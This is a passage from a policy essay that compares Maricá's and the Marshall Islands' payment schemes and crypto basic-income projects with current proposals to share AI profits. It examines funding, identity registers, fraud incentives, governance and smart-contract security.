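Neither Maricá nor the Marshall Islands can fund its payments by creating money. Maricá must back every mumbuca with a real, and the Marshall Islands uses the US dollar and has no central bank. Maricá's oil revenue will end when the fields run dry, and it can fall long before that if prices drop. The Marshall Islands' trust fund is safer because its committee can spend some of the return and reinvest the rest, but only if the committee resists pressure to pay out more. It has already raised Enra's yearly budget from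 about $26 million to $32.5 million.

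## What does this record imply for sharing AI gains through software?

Several companies, legislators and researchers want governments to pay people from the profits of AI, much as Maricá does from its oil royalties. Nobody has made such a payment yet, so the evidence on how much software could help comes from schemes that were much smaller and mostly much less well funded.

### The proposals

Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund two years before Worldcoin's launch. Every year, large companies would give it new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. All citizens over 18 would then receive dollars and shares in their own accounts.

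Altman estimated that the payment would reach about $13,500 a year after a decade. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with $8,500 of it in shares. The estimate does not depend on an AI boom, because he assumed that companies would grow only about as fast as they had over the past century.

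In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute" instead. According to TechSpot, everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman never went into detail. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes a later remark in which Altman preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" to a fixed cash payment.

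Other plans rely on companies' promises. Under *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI companies would commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so big that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. For example, a company that pledged half of any annual profit above $500 billion would owe $50 billion on a profit of $600 billion. Signing costs little, because few companies expect to earn that much, but nobody has tested whether a company that did would pay willingly. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" for all living people.

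In *The AI Dividend*, Raghavan and Schneier (2023) proposed that large technology companies pay Americans for the data used in generative AI. The companies would owe a fee on any product that used data from people who had not explicitly assigned the rights.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms adopting AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal as saying that the returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Tech Policy Press called the fund's mechanisms vague. That is fair, since OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out its funding, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, covered talks about a possible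 donation of shares to the government. Fortune (2026) cited industry estimates of 1% to 5% and added that the government would probably need authorisation from Congress to hold the shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory version in June. According to its summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take 50% of the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares. Each year the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury for direct payments and other purposes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their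 shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

The US government has begun to open investment accounts, called Trump Accounts, for children at birth. The AI company Anthropic (2026) proposed extending them to all working-age adults, starting with young workers and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and putting AI shares into them. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider a basic income, but it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, also argued for giving adults a stake in technology shares.

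| Proposal | Source of the money | Recipients | How it would reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Pledged share of extreme profits | Humanity in general | Donations |
| American Equity Fund | Yearly tax on companies and land | US citizens over 18 | Dollars and shares in personal accounts |
| Universal basic compute | AI companies' computing power | Everybody | Not specified |
| OpenAI's fund | Not settled | Every US citizen | "Directly", without a method |
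| Sanders's bill | One-time tax in shares | Everyone in America | Through the Treasury, without a method |
| Anthropic's accounts | Public money and AI shares | Working-age Americans | Extended Trump Accounts |

Only Altman's 2021 plan and Anthropic's framework specify the type of account that would receive the money, and only Anthropic's framework names a type that already exists. Sanders's summary does not explain how the government would register people. None of the outlines relies on blockchain tokens to pay people.

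### What $100 billion a year would buy

The Congressional Research Service puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. A tenth of $1 trillion is $100 billion, or $12.50 a year for each of the world's 8 billion people. For US residents alone, it would be about $290 each.

| Amount a year | Each person in the world | Each US resident |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | $4 | $100 |
| $100 billion | $12.50 | $290 |
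| $350 billion | $44 | $1,010 |
| $3.4 trillion | $425 | $9,900 |

The $350 billion a year is Sanders's estimate, 5% of a fund worth $7 trillion. If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion and they all donated 5% of their stock, the donations would be worth $700 billion and pay $35 billion a year at the same rate. Even Altman's fund, in the last row, would pay each person only about half of what the Marshall Islands pays each citizen if it were shared among everyone in the world.

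Sanders also promises more than the money can cover. Paying every American $1,000 would use almost all of the $350 billion and leave little for health care, education or housing.

A scheme that shares a fixed sum among whoever has registered pays each member the most when it has the fewest members. If World's 18 million verified users split $100 billion today, each would get about $5,600. That would attract fraud and account-buying before the register had grown or anyone had tested it with large payments. A safer design would pay each member one eight-billionth of the money from the start and save the rest for people who join later.

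### Raising the money

The schemes' smart contracts issued tokens, but buyers and donors supplied nearly all the value. Software would also raise very little money for sharing AI gains, because a smart contract, unlike a government, cannot tax a company.

AI might still make a difference by producing profits large enough to tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared ..." as quoted in Roll Call. But Sanders's fund could not sell its shares, so its payments would have to come from company dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for it to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. According to the bill's summary, the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. Taxpayers would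 not have paid for the shares, but people relying on the dividend would still receive less.

Companies could also move abroad. Altman suggested taxing any company that earned more than a certain share of its revenue in America, wherever it was based. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar idea from Garman, in which companies would contribute to a public fund according to their domestic sales. An earlier list of policy ideas from Anthropic includes tax expert David Gamage's proposal to divide business taxes according to where customers are.

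Software could help calculate the tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for every large AI agent and robot, showing its legal owner, tasks and output. A ledger would then credit shares of a company's added value to workers, AI, robots, data and other capital. Suppose a delivery company adds $1 million of value, the ledger credits half of it to AI and robots, and the company spends $100,000 running them. The remaining $400,000 would be taxable, so a 10% rate would raise $40,000. The rate would rise if the company replaced workers and fall if it trained them.

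Dividing up the value is harder than taxing it. One method Syed and colleagues suggest is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the average amount they add across all the orders in which contributors could join the work. Suppose a driver alone would deliver $60 worth of parcels, the routing software alone would deliver nothing, and the two together would deliver $100 worth. The driver adds $60 when joining first and $100 when joining second, so the driver's share is the average, $80, leaving $20 for the software's contribution.

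But the driver never worked alone, so somebody has to estimate the $60. If the company puts it at $80, the software's taxable share falls from $20 to $10. Syed and colleagues want tamper-resistant logs to stop companies from altering their records later, but such logs would also preserve a false estimate.

A surcharge on each use of an AI model would avoid the problem of dividing up the value. *Token Taxes* proposes one at the point of sale. Here a token is a small piece of text that a model processes, not digital money. Auditors would first check a company's token counts from outside and could later inspect its systems. A 10% surcharge would raise $100 billion if people spent $1 trillion a year on AI. The money would go to the countries where people use AI, probably the rich ones first.

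None of the basic-income schemes taxed anyone, so their record cannot show whether software would do this job well.

### Registering the people

Private schemes checked identity fairly well when they stayed small, as Ğ1 did. Iris scans can rule out duplicates among millions of people, but they cannot show who controls an account afterwards. These limits would probably also affect a worldwide payment but matter much less for an American one, because the US government already has tax and social security records and can prosecute people who cheat.

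Government registers have problems too. Anthropic notes that many US states ran unemployment insurance on old systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic and paid out billions of dollars improperly. It also cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. Many of the rest may not appear on any benefits register.

Larger payments make every weakness more profitable to exploit. Suppose a fake adult identity costs $1,000 to create, requires no deposit and has a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice. With a payment of $1,000 a year, the fraudster loses $900 on average in the first year. With Altman's $13,500, the fraudster gains $350 on average, and more in later years.

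Controlled accounts would also become more attractive. At the median Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues used, a payment of $12.50 is worth about 17 hours' pay, and a worldwide payment of $425 is worth nearly 600. An operator could offer people half the payment and still make a good profit from each account. This is an extrapolation from Idena, which never had more than 16,000 accounts. In a larger scheme, ordinary members might understand the payment better and refuse to share it, or organised crime might get involved.

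AI makes the register harder to defend. It can already pass many tests meant to show that a user is human, and may soon be able to forge most evidence presented on a screen. It can also run accounts. Idena's operators had to recruit hundreds of workers, remind them about sessions and pay them, but an AI agent could do much of that by text message.

Honest people will use AI agents too. If Rosa, the phone repairer, asks an assistant to claim her payment every month, the software receives the same kind of claim as when an operator's program claims for 500 people. Banning all automated claims would mainly hurt people who find the forms difficult. A better rule might let an assistant claim for Rosa if she appears in person once a year, and limit how many people can share a payout account. Nobody has tried this on a large scale.

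### Choosing what to pay in

The lesson that applies most directly to sharing AI gains is that unbacked tokens failed almost everywhere. A scheme with revenue has no reason to convert it into a new currency whose price depends on speculators. WLD holders also had no claim on AI profits, which made the problem worse.

Shares in AI companies are different because their owners have a claim on future profits. Working people might even find them useful as insurance. If AI replaces many jobs, AI companies should be worth more, and if it disappoints, people are more likely to keep their jobs. But this insurance could fail in a recession, when people could lose both their jobs and their dividends. The Congressional Research Service notes that US share prices were historically high in August 2026, that large technology companies made up more than 40% of the S&P 500 index, and that disappointing returns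 on AI investment could increase the risk of a recession.

People who need money will want to sell their shares in a public fund. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these shares, because otherwise the shares would stop reducing inequality. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against future payments from the American Equity Fund. A smart contract can block transfers of a token, but it cannot stop somebody from handing over the private key. A register of legal names prevents sales better, because a court can refuse to enforce the sale of an account, and the agency running the register can restore the account to its owner.

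Letting people spend the income but not sell the underlying shares would be a sensible compromise. It would resemble the Marshall Islands' trust fund, whose beneficiaries cannot cash in their portion of the capital.

Computing power is harder to hand out. Companies already pay for it, so unlike the UBI token, it would have a market from the first day. But Rosa would probably sell hers, since she repairs phones and has little use for a large AI model. Unused computing time can't be saved, so she would have to sell it in advance, most likely to a dealer who buys from thousands of people at a discount. AI companies could instead sell the computing power themselves and send her the money. Receiving the computing power itself would matter mainly to people who expect companies to ration access to the best models.

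### Making the payment

Software worked best at sending the money. Even schemes whose tokens became worthless credited their members on time until somebody hacked the contract or the operators stopped it. Software could send out AI gains in the same way without needing a blockchain. Maricá made its payments with ordinary databases, and hardly anyone used the Marshall Islands' blockchain wallet.

Transaction costs matter most for tiny payments across borders. A worldwide payment of $12.50 a year comes to about $1.04 a month. If each transfer costs 50 cents, monthly payments lose nearly half their value and a single annual payment loses 4%. Some blockchains charge much less than that, which helps if recipients can spend the tokens or exchange them cheaply. The Berlin shops' need for euros suggests that most recipients would soon want ordinary money, so the cost of cashing out may matter more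 than the blockchain's fee.

Identity checks also take a larger share of a small payment. A check costing $5 a person would use 40% of the first year's $12.50, but less than 2% of a $290 payment to Americans.

Maricá spent an amount equal to nearly 10% of its payments on running its bank, much of it on staff who help people in person. At that rate, distributing $100 billion would cost almost $10 billion. AI could cut the cost by answering routine questions in people's own languages, but some people would still need a person's help with a lost phone or a wrongly closed account.

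### Changing the rules

Online voting was the weakest part of the private schemes. The few people who held the keys or the most tokens, or who were best at recruiting, had the most influence. A system for sharing AI gains would probably have the same problem, and a fund of billions of dollars would be a much more attractive target for anyone seeking that influence.

Suppose World's 18 million verified users had equal votes over a fund and 3% of them voted, roughly the turnout when Proof of Humanity's members created the DAO for the UBI token. Somebody with just over 540,000 bought accounts could outvote them. At the $30 or so that dealers asked for an account in 2023, that would cost about $16 million. The real cost would be higher, because the price would rise once accounts carried votes worth buying, and World's selfie check would make some bought accounts useless. But even $1.6 billion,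 100 times as much, would be worth paying for control of $100 billion a year.

Altman worried about voters as well as outsiders, and suggested a constitutional amendment to keep people from repeatedly voting themselves more money. Sanders would rely on a seven-member commission that the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with at most four members from one party. These safeguards depend on courts and elections, which software cannot provide.

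The most important decision, whether to pay out the revenue or invest it, is also political. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several taxes on AI and robots in a simulated economy. Returning the money to households reduced inequality the most but left the public with no savings. Putting it into a fund built up public ownership but reduced inequality less in the near term. A smart contract can carry out either choice and stop officials from quietly changing it later.

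Officials have disagreed about who should hold the shares. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complained that every current proposal leaves the shares with the government. That is true of Sanders's bill but not of Anthropic's accounts, which would belong to individuals.

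### When AI can read the contract

GoodDollar lost its reserve because of one fault in its software. AI can now search code for such faults much faster than human auditors can. Because anyone can read a public smart contract, thieves and defenders can run the same search.

Defenders can act first by having AI examine a contract before they put any money into it. The AI can even write a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Such a proof could rule out many kinds of theft, but it would not help if the specification were wrong, for example because it let an official add fake members.

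After launch, attackers have the advantage of speed, because an AI agent can exploit a newly discovered fault within minutes. This strengthens the case for accountable guardians who can pause a contract, although having them sacrifices some of the independence from institutions that attracted people to blockchains. A large scheme should also split its money among several contracts and limit daily withdrawals.

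The evidence is limited because GoodDollar is a single case from before AI was good at finding flaws in smart contracts. AI may make carefully checked contracts safer than those of 2023 and neglected ones much more dangerous.

### Will states pay foreigners?

Some people think only software independent of governments could share AI's gains with the whole world, and recent proposals support their doubts about governments. Sanders would pay people in America, Altman's 2021 plan was for US citizens, and OpenAI's fund would be for "every citizen". Yet Sanders justifies the payment by pointing out that AI companies trained their models on the work and knowledge of humanity. If that creates a right to a dividend, a Kenyan novelist or a Filipino call-centre worker has it too. Governments have little reason to tax their own companies for people who cannot vote in their elections.

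Software can reach people whom states leave out. Private schemes accepted emigrants, refugees and people without documents, and some registered members in dozens of countries. A company or donor that wanted to pay everyone would not need permission from nearly 200 governments, but the bans on World's scans show that governments could still block it.

World has scanned millions of people but has found nobody willing to fund a lasting income for them. Its supporters could argue that AI profits were still small and that a register has to exist before anybody will pay into it, but this would be more convincing if an AI company had made a binding promise to pay. A donor might not need a new register or a blockchain, since GiveDirectly was already sending money to Kenyan villagers without either.

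### Is software only plumbing?

The opposite view is that revenue and institutions are the hard parts and that software only moves the money. Maricá and the Marshall Islands had both and paid people meaningful amounts, while private schemes with more inventive software paid a few cents or dollars. The bill's summary also points to Alaska, whose oil fund predates blockchains, holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

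This explains the record better than the choice of blockchain or identity check does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the governments also had existing registers, legal powers and a small territory. No private scheme has received a billion dollars a year, so we don't know whether such a scheme's software could handle that much.

Administrative systems can also affect who gets paid. During the pandemic, some American states took months to deliver emergency extensions to unemployment benefits that Congress had already funded. Anthropic therefore wants governments to invest in identity, payment and data systems before a crisis. A country that passed Sanders's bill would still need a list of its residents and a way to pay people without bank accounts. These are reasons to improve ordinary government software rather than issue tokens.

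### Software with a treaty behind it

Software might be most useful for a payment that governments fund together. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. If countries agreed to a levy on AI sales and a treaty body collected $100 billion a year, it could pay $12.50 to everyone in the world or $100 each to a billion people in the poorest countries. Paying the poorest would be a much better use of the money.

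The treaty body could give each country an amount based on independent population estimates, not on the number of accounts it registers. A government that allowed fake accounts would then reduce the payments to its own people and gain nothing from other countries. A public ledger would let outsiders check how much each government received and passed on. Where a government had no register or refused to pay a minority, the body could let charities enrol people using in-person checks, webs of trust or iris scans.

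The ledger could not show whether officials controlled some of the accounts, so inspectors would still have to visit a random sample of recipients. Some people might also register in two countries, but with payments of $100 a year, the body could tolerate some double registration instead of scanning a billion people's irises.

The closest precedent is the Marshall Islands' trust fund, which a treaty financed with money that no private scheme could raise. But it pays only about 41,000 people, partly as compensation for specific harm that one country did to another. Few rich countries accept that they owe a similar debt to everyone affected by AI, and no international body has the power to collect an AI levy.
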